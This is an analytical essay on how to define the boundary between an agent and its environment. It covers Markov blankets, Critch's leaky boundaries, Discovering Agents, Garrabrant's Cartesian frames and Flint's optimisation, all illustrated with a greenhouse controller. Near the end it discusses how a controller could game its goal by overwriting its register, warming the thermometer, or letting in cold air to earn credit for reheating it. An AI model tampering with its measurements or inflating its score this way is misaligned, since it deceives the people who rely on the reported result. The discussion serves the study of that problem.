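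Friston illustrated the idea in 2013 with a simulated soup of particles. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe it, the particles move through a thick fluid and affect one another at short range by both Newtonian and electrochemical forces, though a third exert no electrochemical force. The soup settles into a blob. Friston then draws a network with an arrow from each particle to every particle it affects electrochemically. He labels the eight most densely connected particles internal and takes their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. In a picture of the blob, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane.

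Friston's choices helped determine this boundary, even though it seems like one that nobody put there. He left the Newtonian forces out of the network without explaining why, and he decided how many particles would be internal. The membrane is also less surprising than it looks, because when particles affect only their near neighbours, the ones that interact with a cluster must be next to it.

The labels don't always match the ordinary meanings of sensing and acting, either. Under Friston's 2013 rule, a blanket variable is sensory if some external variable affects it directly, and active if none does. In the greenhouse, this makes the reading sensory and the heater active, as we would expect. But no variable in the diagram affects the switch, so it is active too, and the grower flipping it counts as one of the controller's actions. If we added the grower's mood to the diagram, with an arrow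 to the switch, the switch would become sensory.

Bruineberg and colleagues show the same problem with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the brain can both activate the motor neurons in a patient's spine. If we count the brain's command as an internal state and the spinal neurons as active states, the hammer is part of the patient's Markov blanket. We could instead count the spinal neurons as internal and the leg's movement as active, but then anyone who might kick the leg would be part of the blanket too.

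### Blankets in models and blankets in bodies

Bruineberg and colleagues mainly criticize Friston and many of his followers for mistaking a feature of a model for a physical boundary. They call a set of variables in a scientist's diagram a "Pearl blanket" and a boundary that is supposed to exist in the organism itself a "Friston blanket".

A Pearl blanket depends on which variables the scientist includes. In the simple diagram of the reflex, the hammer acts directly on the spinal neurons. A more detailed diagram would put the tendon and the muscle in between, and the hammer would no longer be part of the blanket. The scientist could go on adding closer causes until the blanket consisted of chemicals at the nearest synapse. The data also restrict the choice, since a brain scan that measures blocks of tissue can't support a model of single neurons. Scientists usually pick the model that accounts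 for their data most simply. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that the organism has a boundary wherever the model has one.

The charge is strongest against writers who treat the two as the same thing, such as the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who writes that an agent disappears if its Markov blanket breaks down. It has less force against the philosopher Andy Clark, whom Bruineberg and colleagues also quote. Clark holds that a blanket in a good model indicates some real boundary responsible for the independence, and that there can be many such boundaries, which can move. He seems right about the greenhouse. The diagram has no arrow from the air to the program because the controller has a casing and a single wire to the thermometer, and both exist whether or not anyone draws the diagram.

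The paper drew more than thirty published commentaries. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that Markov blankets are highly unusual in living systems. Intuitions about blankets come from networks without loops or time. Organisms and their surroundings, however, constantly act on each other, and this couples them throughout.

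The greenhouse has this problem as soon as we let it run for more than a minute. The heater warms the air, which changes the next reading. After a hot day, the soil is still warm and the controller's memory holds a record of high readings. Even if we know the current reading and the current state of the heater and switch, the memory gives us more information about the soil, because both were affected by yesterday's heat. So the variables that formed a perfect blanket in the five-variable diagram no longer form one.

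Another commentator defended real boundaries, arguing that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary between agent and environment. Scientists use extra assumptions to pick one out, but the commentator held that these assumptions aren't arbitrary and don't make blankets mere tools. It is easy to accept that there is no single boundary, since a person and a cell in that person's hand can both have one. In defending the extra assumptions, the commentator accepted Bruineberg and colleagues' argument that a blanket can't locate a real boundary without them.

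### Critch's leaky boundaries

Living things have boundaries that leak, and a definition that demands perfect independence will miss most of them. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and measures how much gets through. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment t into the interior or viscera (V), the active boundary (A), which the viscera mostly control, the passive boundary (P), which the surroundings mostly control, and the environment (E). He then defines two kinds of leakage:

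```
infiltration = I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )
exfiltration = I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )
```

Here I is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the variable after the semicolon provides about the variables before it once everything after the bar is known. The observer averages each quantity over time or takes its maximum. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

Suppose electrical interference from a neighbour's pump reaches the controller's memory through a badly shielded cable. The pump runs half the time, and while it runs, the controller's next command is a coin toss. The rest of the time, the command follows from the program, its memory and the reading. Infiltration is then 0.31 bits per step. If the pump ran only 1% of the time, infiltration would be about 0.035 bits. The thermometer's reading never adds to infiltration, however much it changes what the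 program does, because it arrives through P.

Critch assumes that the observer already knows the controller's current memory, and counts as a leak only what the environment adds to a prediction of its next state. Warm soil adds nothing to that prediction, even though it shares a past with the memory, so it doesn't count as a leak. The definition can therefore find a tight boundary in a system with loops, where a blanket defined for a single moment would fail.

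Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that maintain its boundary. He describes the system by a decision rule, which predicts the next V and A from the current V, A and P without using E. No such rule can fit perfectly if any infiltration occurs. The system must act to keep the rule accurate, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane. The rule's fit measures how well an observer can predict the system's choices, not how good those choices are. A decision rule can also include opening the boundary. When two paramecia (single-celled organisms) exchange DNA, each may be following its own decision rule, so Critch counts the exchange as a boundary crossing but not a violation.

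Scott Garrabrant uses "boundary" only for divisions of physical space and "frame" for divisions of a space of features. He agreed with most of the essay, but in a comment he doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs to either the active or the passive part. Critch suggested calculating how much the viscera and the environment each control a feature, and using the result to assign it to a part. Garrabrant answered that both might control some features and neither might control others. The greenhouse register illustrates his point, because the thermometer and the program both write to it. Critch's calculation would put the register in P or A depending on which of them currently had more influence, so the assignment could change from day to day.

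The measurements also depend on which histories the observer considers. An observer who recorded the greenhouse only in summer, when the neighbour never used the pump, would find no infiltration, although the cable was just as badly shielded. In a world where very little happens, many arbitrary divisions would look like good boundaries because nothing tested them. Critch's definition is a way to check a proposed boundary but doesn't by itself supply one, so somebody has to propose V, A, P and E before measuring anything.

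### An agent that moves

In 2023, Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket can follow an agent whose path depends on what it meets.

Imagine a row of three cells, left, middle and right. The agent starts in the middle. A signal then arrives, which is equally likely to be "left" or "right", and the agent steps that way. A physical model of this world has a variable for what each cell contains at each time, and a blanket in this model encloses a fixed set of those variables. We want a set that contains the whole agent and nothing else:

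| What the blanket encloses | If the agent steps left | If the agent steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Middle cell before the step | Misses the agent after the step | Misses the agent after the step |
| Middle cell before, left cell after | Contains exactly the agent | Misses the agent after the step and contains an empty cell |
| Middle cell before, both side cells after | Contains the agent and an empty cell | Contains the agent and an empty cell |

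No choice works in both columns. If the row were longer and the agent took ten steps, each in response to a new signal, it could end up in any of 11 cells. A blanket sure to contain it at the end would also contain ten empty cells. If the agent always stepped left, the second row of the table would be a perfect answer. But responding to one's surroundings is a large part of being an agent, so the argument applies to nearly everything we would want to find.

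Waiting for the signal before drawing the Markov blanket doesn't help, because independence is a property of the model before anyone knows the values of its variables. To someone who knew all the values, no variable would give any information about another, so every set would count as a blanket. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of Demski's view written as an invented conversation, makes the same argument about a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. It also reports that three other researchers disagreed strongly.

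Demski acknowledged that one could work around this by building a model with a node for the agent at each moment, wherever it was. But he objected that anyone who could build such a model would already have found the agent.

The researcher John Wentworth replied that this idea of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, not only a set of nodes that cuts the causal diagram in two. In the row of cells, "what is in the agent's cell" is a valid random variable. Its value after the step comes from the left cell if the signal was "left" and from the right cell if it was "right". We can define variables for the temperature of the agent's skin or the light that falls on it in the same way, and they move with the agent.

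Wentworth thought part of Eisenstat's argument survived, since we would presumably have to know where the agent is before we could know which variable is the blanket. Demski, by then arguing the other side, objected that he could know that skin temperature and lighting together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right. A biologist can define "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin" and work out what follows from it before seeing a grasshopper. But the biologist still needs some way to recognise a grasshopper, and the blanket condition alone doesn't provide one.

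Demski no longer endorses the argument in its original form. He accepted that it wrongly assumed a blanket must correspond neatly to a causal model. The correction has a cost, because variables that follow an agent around need not have the causal properties that we want from inputs and outputs. Independence has no direction. These two diagrams imply exactly the same independences:

```
air  →  reading  →  program
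program  →  reading  →  air
```

In both diagrams, the air and the program are independent once we know the reading. The reading is an input to the program in the first and an output in the second. To tell them apart, we need to know what would happen if someone changed the reading. For a variable such as "skin temperature, wherever the skin is", it may be unclear what changing it would involve. An experimenter could heat the skin or move the animal into the sun, with different effects on everything else. One of Demski's readers suggested accepting only variables for which every such change corresponds to consistent changes in the underlying physics. That would make the distinction between inputs and outputs meaningful again, but Wentworth's definition of a blanket doesn't require it.

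### Agents as systems that would adapt

A different approach, based on interventions, appears in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent roughly as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects on the world. A company that learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price would change its prices. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A purely statistical description of what happened can make the rock look like a very effective agent, and only an intervention, such as widening the pipe, reveals the difference.

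In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, those numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays put but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

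To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's decision is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for the outcome is the usual location of the cheese. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. The mouse must be able to learn about each change to a mechanism, for instance because the experimenter keeps the cheese in its new place for many trials. Even a clever mouse can't adjust if the cheese moves in only one trial.

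Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position was only a means of getting the cheese. But its response to the location of the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect of eating it in the model. The procedure therefore labels getting the cheese as the goal and the choice of left or right as the decision. An engineer could use the same test on the greenhouse controller by disconnecting the register from the air. If a controller that could adapt then stopped responding to changes in how the heater affected the air, warmth had only been a means of getting a high number.

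Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under fairly demanding assumptions. Agents must always choose optimally and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way. That is unrealistic for a mouse but much less so for a simulated agent, where experiments are easy to run. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds decisions if the right variables and interventions are available, but it may also identify some that aren't there.

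By this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if somebody replaced the greenhouse heater with a cooler. It would go on switching the cooler on whenever the air got cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't once training stops.

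They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their direction from whatever made them. But it stretches the idea of a boundary a long way. A grower who wanted to know which object in the greenhouse was the agent would learn that the agent included the engineer who designed the controller several years earlier in another city. For a controller that keeps learning after installation, the answer is much closer to what the grower expected, because the device would detect the change and adjust. By this test, a system's ability to learn affects where its boundary is, even if the system never learns anything about the boundary.

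The method identifies which variables are decisions, what those decisions depend on and what goals they serve. This gives the agent an interface and a goal, but not a surface with the agent on one side, as a Markov blanket would. The method groups decisions by the goals they serve, so two controllers that adapted to keep the same bench warm would count as one agent, even if they stood at opposite ends of the greenhouse. Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter starts with a list of variables and a way to measure and set each of them, so someone has to divide the world into "position", "decision" and "cheese" before the first experiment. Their approach can correct a wrong guess about which variable is the agent's choice, but it can't find the choice if the list leaves it out.

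### Searching unlabelled data

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tries to do without the list of meaningful variables. Suppose an observer receives recordings from a simulated world as columns of numbers, with no indication of what any column represents. A label such as "player 1's position" would already assume that there was a player and that this column belonged to it. Zarncke wrote a program that looks for agents in such data as follows:

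1. It discards columns that hardly change.
2. It groups the rest into N clusters according to how much information they share.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces N and tries again.
5. It sorts the variables in each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treats everything else as external.

The test in the third step is close to Critch's. A cluster's next internal state should be nearly independent of the next state of everything outside it, given the cluster's current internal, sensory and active variables. Zarncke tried the program on simulated worlds containing a few very simple agents, such as controllers with a handful of possible states. The program found agents but also made some instructive mistakes.

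The program soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. Zarncke points out that such agents aren't independent, so a strict blanket test should reject a boundary between them. The fourth step makes this worse, because after every failed test the program tries fewer and larger clusters. It doesn't allow for a boundary that is in the right place but leaks more than ε. A higher ε would separate more of the interacting agents, but it might also accept boundaries around things that aren't agents. The data don't determine how much leakage is too much, so the programmer still sets this part of the boundary.

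The program also had trouble classifying variables that rarely changed, because it had too little evidence about them. Zarncke redesigned the simulated agents to avoid rare changes, which makes the results less informative about real systems. For example, an emergency shut-off valve may be one of the most important parts of a controller, yet it might not move during a year of recording.

The method has further limits. It requires data from inside the agents, which is impossible to get from people, though it may be feasible with AI systems. If it misses a variable that affects several others, it may put boundaries in the wrong places. Zarncke is particularly concerned about agents based on large language models, which may run on several computers and rely on human operators. The computation required grows very quickly with the number of variables, and an agent that changes its behaviour during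 the recording may distort the analysis. Zarncke doesn't claim to have an algorithm that works on real-world data.

Moving agents also remain a problem, because each column records only what is in one place. Zarncke hopes to replace the raw columns with quantities that stay the same as an agent moves, much as Wentworth proposed. Other recent methods let a variable's label change over time, so a piece of matter can be part of an object's blanket at one moment and part of the environment at the next.

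Zarncke was most surprised that several solar panels in different places, all responding to the sun in the same way, came out as a single agent. This is reasonable for an observer who only watches, because nothing in the recording distinguishes one panel's behaviour from another's. Two greenhouse controllers with the same program and the same readings would merge for the same reason. But someone who put a cloth over one panel could tell it from the others, because only that panel would react. Zarncke says that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues describe are a promising direction, but left them out of this work.

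## Boundaries as a choice of description

Every method for discovering a boundary starts with choices someone makes before looking at the data. Critch's observer proposes what is inside and outside, the experimenter in *Discovering Agents* lists the variables, and Zarncke sets how much leakage his program will accept. One response is to accept that such choices are unavoidable and treat a boundary as part of a description of the world. On this view, no description is the only right one, so a theory of agents should work under many of them.

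### The umbrella matrix

Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, turned this view into a mathematical theory. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) starts with a set of possible worlds, none of which comes divided into agent and environment, and adds an agent's point of view afterwards. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each combination. When the sets are finite, we can write the function as a matrix. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain:

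```
               rain               sun
umbrella       umbrella, rain     umbrella, sun
no umbrella    none, rain         none, sun
```

The matrix's rows are the person's options, and its columns are the environment's possibilities. It has no labels for actions or observations, because Garrabrant derives both from the pattern of worlds.

A property is a set of worlds, such as the two in which the person has an umbrella. The agent can ensure a property if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can prevent it if some row contains no such worlds. An agent that can do both controls the property. This person controls whether they carry an umbrella, since they have one in every world in the top row and in no world in the bottom row. They don't control the rain, because each row contains a rainy world and a sunny one.

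With this definition, a theorist doesn't have to decide exactly where an action ends. Sutton and Barto asked whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals or torques at the tyres. The driver controls both if they can bring about or prevent each of them.

Now suppose the person looks outside before deciding. This gives them two more options:

```
                         rain               sun
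umbrella                 umbrella, rain     umbrella, sun
no umbrella              none, rain         none, sun
umbrella only in rain    umbrella, rain     none, sun
umbrella only in sun     none, rain         umbrella, sun
```

An agent observes a property if it can make its choices depend on that property. Formally, for any two of its options, it must also have an option that does the same as the first when the property holds and the same as the second when it doesn't. Suppose the property is rain and the two options are "umbrella" and "no umbrella". The third row matches "umbrella" in the rain and "no umbrella" in the sun. Every other pair of options also has a matching row, so this person observes the rain. The person in the smaller matrix doesn't, because the combined option is missing.

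Garrabrant proves that no agent can both observe and control the same property, as long as the environment has at least one possibility. If a person who controls whether they carry an umbrella could also observe it, they would need an option equivalent to "if I carry an umbrella, I don't, and if I don't, I do", which is impossible. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this result, since the facts an agent observes seem to come before the facts it controls.

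The theorem also applies to the greenhouse register, with warm air in place of the rain and a high number in place of the umbrella. A program that can make the number high or low at any temperature controls the number, so it can't observe the number in the same frame. It may observe the number in a frame for a later moment, after it has chosen what to write. Garrabrant's operation for this, externalising, moves part of the agent into the environment.

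The four umbrella worlds allow other frames too, including two extreme ones. This table leaves out properties that hold in every world or in none:

| Agent | What it controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| A person who doesn't look outside | Whether they have an umbrella | Nothing |
| A person who looks first | Whether they have an umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | Whether it rains |
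| The person and the weather together | Everything | Nothing |
| A powerless bystander | Nothing | Everything |

The last row holds even if the powerless bystander is blind, because the bystander has only one option, and combining that option with itself gives the same option. Garrabrant accepts this counterintuitive result because his theory is about what an agent can base its choices on, and the bystander has no choices to make.

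He also adds a third possibility for the environment, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. This column contains the same meteor world in every row. The person can't prevent that world, so they no longer control anything, even whether they have an umbrella. They can still ensure that they have an umbrella unless the meteor strikes, and they regain control if we assume that it won't. A frame can therefore include worlds in which the agent never exists, but only as outcomes that the environment determines.

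### Changing the level of detail

What an agent can observe depends on how much detail the description includes. Suppose we record only whether the person gets wet, which happens when it rains and they have no umbrella. The larger matrix becomes:

```
                         rain    sun
umbrella                 dry     dry
no umbrella              wet     dry
umbrella only in rain    dry     dry
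umbrella only in sun     wet     dry
```

The last two rows now repeat the first two. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) counts two frames as equivalent if they match once we delete duplicate rows and columns. By this standard, the person who looks outside and the person who doesn't are equivalent agents. Looking first makes a difference only if the description distinguishes carrying an umbrella in the sun from leaving it at home.

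Agents can also overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a corporation that is a single agent at one level, a set of departments at another, and a set of employees at a third. An assistant in the sales department can be a subagent of that department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department. A theory that allows only one boundary between an agent and everything else can't represent these relationships.

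### Dividing objects and dividing states

Garrabrant distinguishes boundaries, which divide a collection of objects, from frames, which divide the possible states of the world. In a room with two lamps that can each be on or off, we can draw a boundary by putting the left lamp inside and the right lamp outside. To construct a frame, we look for two features that vary independently and together determine which of the four states the room is in. One such pair is "the left lamp is on" and "the right lamp is on", which corresponds to the boundary. We can also pair either of these features with "the lamps match". Every boundary gives us a frame, but these last two frames don't come from a boundary between the lamps.

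Garrabrant usually prefers frames because the world doesn't come with a list of objects. Anyone who starts with such a list has already drawn many of the boundaries, perhaps badly. His main examples are genes, memes and algorithms. The same algorithm might run on two greenhouse controllers while an engineer works out its next output on paper. It would be hard to draw a line around the atoms that make up this algorithm, but its output is still a feature of the world's state. Garrabrant expects such things to become more powerful relative to physical organisms. He once hoped to find a single set of basic features underlying every frame, but now doubts that one exists.

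He also allows for a thick boundary that belongs to both sides, which suits the register. Suppose the program, the register and the air each have two states. The inside (program and register) then has four states, and so does the outside (register and air). Multiplying these gives 16 combinations, but half are impossible because they put the register in two different states at once. For each number in the register, either program state can occur with either air state, which gives the correct total of eight.

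Critch agreed with the distinction but objected to the terminology. He wanted "boundary" to include social boundaries, which are hard to describe by sorting particles but which he thinks often form Markov blankets among more abstract variables. He suggested calling a division of objects a partition and a division of states a factorisation. Garrabrant agreed and explained that he had intended his terms only for the essay that introduced them. More importantly, he conceded that his framework cannot represent the direction of influence, which Critch's active and passive boundaries represent.

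### Whether a thermostat is an agent

A Cartesian frame specifies the options an agent would have, but not whether something is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that this also depends on the observer's choices. They use a 2009 account of agency by Barandiaran and others, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. An observer needs some prior commitment to check each condition.

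It is hard to identify a system's goal from its behaviour because every system behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have the same difficulty, because a reward that is always zero is consistent with anything a system does. To rule out such goals, an observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

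The observer also has to decide what counts as adapting. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule connecting temperature to output has to change. The stricter standard resembles the one in *Discovering Agents*, under which an ordinary thermostat is not an agent.

These arguments differ in strength. Choosing a boundary determines which object we are asking about, so different boundaries naturally give different answers. Observers who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts may agree about everything it does and differ only over the word "adapts". The argument about goals is stronger, because two observers could agree on the boundary, the vocabulary and the complete record of behaviour, and still infer different goals.

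Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof, for later work. In physics, a train passenger's speed also depends on the reference frame, and physicists can convert it from one frame to another. Nobody has comparable rules for converting one observer's verdict about a thermostat into another's. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) deals with disagreement differently. It notes that interpretations of agency may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes, and proposes that a theory should cover all the levels.

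### Swapping the agent and the environment

Some mathematical definitions even allow the agent and the environment to swap roles. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues define the two symmetrically, so exchanging the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. After the exchange, the greenhouse is an agent that observes heater commands and responds with thermometer readings. Garrabrant's frames have the same symmetry. If we exchange the rows and columns of the umbrella matrix, the weather becomes an agent that controls whether it rains.

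Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. Empowerment is the system's influence on what it observes, and plasticity is the influence of its observations on what it does. This test excludes Garrabrant's bystander, whose behaviour never varies.

However, they also prove that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. Suppose "on" leads to a warm reading 90% of the time and "off" leads to one 10% of the time. If both commands are equally likely, a command provides about 0.53 bits of information about the next reading. That figure is both the controller's empowerment over this step and the greenhouse's plasticity. So whenever the controller passes the test, the greenhouse passes too. The test can detect that two systems influence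 each other, but it can't show which of them is the agent.

### Optimisation without an agent

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system without having to divide it into agent and environment. He considers the whole physical system, including whatever acts and whatever it acts on. The system is optimising if it tends to move from a broad range of configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed.

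One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess, x. It measures the error as (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the guess. If the guess is 1, the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.004. The guesses keep rising towards 1.41421. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it comes back down to the same answer. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but a negative one leads to −1.41421 instead.

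A tree is an optimising system because it grows a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls don't form one, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite isn't one, because it stays in whatever orbit a push gives it. But we can't separate the part of the tree that optimises from the part that it optimises. Flint compares trying to do so to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

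In this theory, the separation between agent and environment is a matter of degree, which Flint calls duality. A robot that moves a vase has high duality because it can cope if someone pushes the vase, but a tiny change to its memory can stop it working. Similarly, the greenhouse controller warms the air again after someone opens a window for a minute, but the temperature no longer recovers if someone cuts the wire to the heater. An experimenter could use this difference to find the control equipment without first deciding what its inputs and outputs are. Flint also measures retargetability, which is high if a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing the controller's temperature setting has this effect, while a ball rolling into a valley has no such setting.

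Flint's definition still depends on which configurations the observer counts. One reader objected that a program that keeps setting a variable to zero reduces 256 possible values to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 quintillion to one if it has 64. The 64-bit version seems to be a far stronger optimiser when measured by the size of the starting range, although its task is no harder.

### If every frame is allowed

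These theories make it easy to call anything an agent. We could write a matrix in which a rock has the options "roll left" and "roll right", and the rock would then control which way it rolls. *Defining optimization* describes a similar problem, in which someone takes any path a system follows and claims the system was optimising for exactly that outcome. The essay doesn't present this as a serious threat, but says a good definition should clear it up.

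Garrabrant's theory doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. We need another reason to reject the rock's matrix. Determinism doesn't distinguish the rock from a deterministic controller, because the rock always rolls the same way in the same conditions and the controller always sends the same command in the same state. To give either one's matrix a second row, we have to imagine changing something inside the rock or the controller.

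Flint's idea of retargetability identifies a real difference between the controller and the rock. If we change one number in the controller, it will hold the greenhouse at a new temperature through cold nights and open windows. We could file down one side of the rock to make it roll right, but on a different slope it might roll left again. The controller's options therefore correspond to results it can bring about in many circumstances, and the rock's don't. An experimenter can test this, so which frames are reasonable depends partly on facts about the system.

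Some frames are also preferable because they predict better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating certain systems as agents is the most useful way to understand them, and Abel and colleagues suggest that this could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If we treat a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 °C, we can predict its response to an open window or a crowd of visitors without knowing how it works. Treating a rock as wanting to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. "It always sets the room to 20 °C" describes the broken thermostat just as well as any goal does, and more simply. How much a frame helps depends on who is using it, and an engineer with a wiring diagram may have little need to mention goals, but choosing a useless frame doesn't make it predict well.

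Abel and colleagues therefore go too far when they call these choices arbitrary. Their own proposal to compare principles for choosing frames makes sense only if some choices are better than others. Several boundaries can also be legitimate without being arbitrary. One manager can treat the corporation as the agent while another treats the sales department as the agent, and both can be right about what each controls.

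Garrabrant's theory lets us compare agents in different frames. If every option of one agent has a counterpart with the same results in another agent's frame, the second agent is at least as strong as the first. (The full definition, called a morphism, also matches up the environments.) Both options of the person who doesn't look outside have counterparts for the person who looks, but "umbrella only in rain" has no counterpart for the person who doesn't look. Anyone who accepts the two matrices therefore has to agree that the person who looks is stronger.

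### Whether an agent can stay neutral

A theorist can use one frame today and another tomorrow. An agent has less freedom, because a frame determines which outcomes it compares when it chooses. Consider again the game in which a program plays against an exact copy of itself. One frame puts the copy in the environment:

```
          copy plays C    copy plays D
play C         2               0
play D         3               1
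```

Defecting earns 1 more in both columns. Another frame puts both programs inside the agent:

```
               payoff to each
both play C          2
both play D          1
```

In this frame, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. The program has to play C or D even if it doesn't choose a frame.

The program could try to compromise by giving the joint frame a weight of p and the separate frame a weight of 1 − p. The advantage of cooperating would be p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1, or 2p − 1, so the program would cooperate if p was above one half. But if frames are only descriptions, neither has a probability of being the true one, so it is unclear what p measures. We could instead interpret p as the probability that the other program will make the same move, whatever that move is. The program is then uncertain about the world, and it has already adopted a single larger frame, in which the other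 program may match its move, always cooperate or always defect. That frame gives one player a definite list of options, C and D.

An agent can remain neutral when all the frames it considers recommend the same action, and it can hedge between frames that share a list of options. It can do neither without a list of options. Garrabrant treats the division into agent and environment as central to decision theory because it lets an agent think of the world as a function of its actions.

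Researchers run into a milder version of the same problem. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* describes a workshop where discussion of a function written as h: E × A → E × A was slow and difficult because each participant had different assumptions about what the symbols meant. The essay recommends that the organisers of a future workshop fix the meanings in advance and change them only for a good reason.

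An agent could treat its own frame this way, committing to it to act and revising it when the evidence requires. Suppose the greenhouse controller starts with a frame in which it observes the register's number, then finds that it can set the number to any value at any temperature. By Garrabrant's theorem, it can't observe and control the number in the same frame. Its old description of itself was therefore wrong, which gives it more than a practical reason to change frames.

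## What follows from requiring agents to pursue changes in the world

Moving the boundary changes what a goal about inputs refers to, so a controller that redraws its boundary may also change its goal. The grower wanted warm air, not a particular number in the register or reading on the thermometer. It therefore seems natural to require an agent to pursue changes in the world, whatever its instruments show.

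Requiring agents to pursue changes in the world can mean two things. Some definitions of agency count a system as an agent only if it is the source of changes in its surroundings. Designers sometimes require that an agent's goals concern the world rather than its inputs. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Being the source of a change

Abel and colleagues took their conditions for agency largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). One condition, that an agent must be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, is hard to state.

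One way to distinguish what a system does from what happens to it is to ask whether the system supplies the energy. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane spends its own energy, while a cell that bursts because water has rushed in does not. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, and gliding is still something the bird does. Another way is to measure statistically how much the system influences its surroundings. But someone diving into the sea and someone falling off the same cliff move almost identically, apart from a split second at the top.

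Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker condition, which they call interactional asymmetry. If S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment, then

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S)        (p is part of Q)
```

The first two lines describe two systems that affect each other under a set of conditions, Q. In the third line, the agent's own state also changes some of those conditions during some interval T. For example, the diver's muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The environment doesn't usually change the conditions in this way, though it can by accident.

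The greenhouse controller meets this condition when it switches on the heater. It also does so when it overwrites the register, because the program is causing a change outside itself. The condition doesn't require the change to be useful to anyone.

In the opposite case, a cat warms her kitten. Barandiaran and colleagues say the warming satisfies one of the kitten's own goals, but the kitten isn't the agent, because the mother drives the interaction. Similarly, the air in the greenhouse may reach 20 °C on a sunny day with the heater off, which satisfies a goal about the air although the controller has done nothing.

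A designer could cause problems by confusing the requirement that an agent pursue a change with the requirement that it cause the change itself. The grower wants warm air, even if the sun provides the heat. If the grower scored the controller only on warming that it had caused itself, a controller that could also open the vents could raise its score by letting in cold air at night and then heating it.

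### Three ways to raise a number

Suppose the controller can do one of three things on a cold morning. It can run the heater, switch on a small lamp next to the thermometer, or write a number to the register. The costs are in the same units as the temperatures:

| Action | Air | Reading | Register | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the air | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Warm the thermometer | 10 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
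| Overwrite the register | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

If a goal's score is the value it refers to minus the cost, the best action depends on where along this chain the goal is attached:

| Action | Goal about the register | Goal about the reading | Goal about the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the air | 17 | 17 | **17** |
| Warm the thermometer | 24 | **24** | 9 |
| Overwrite the register | **30** | 10 | 10 |

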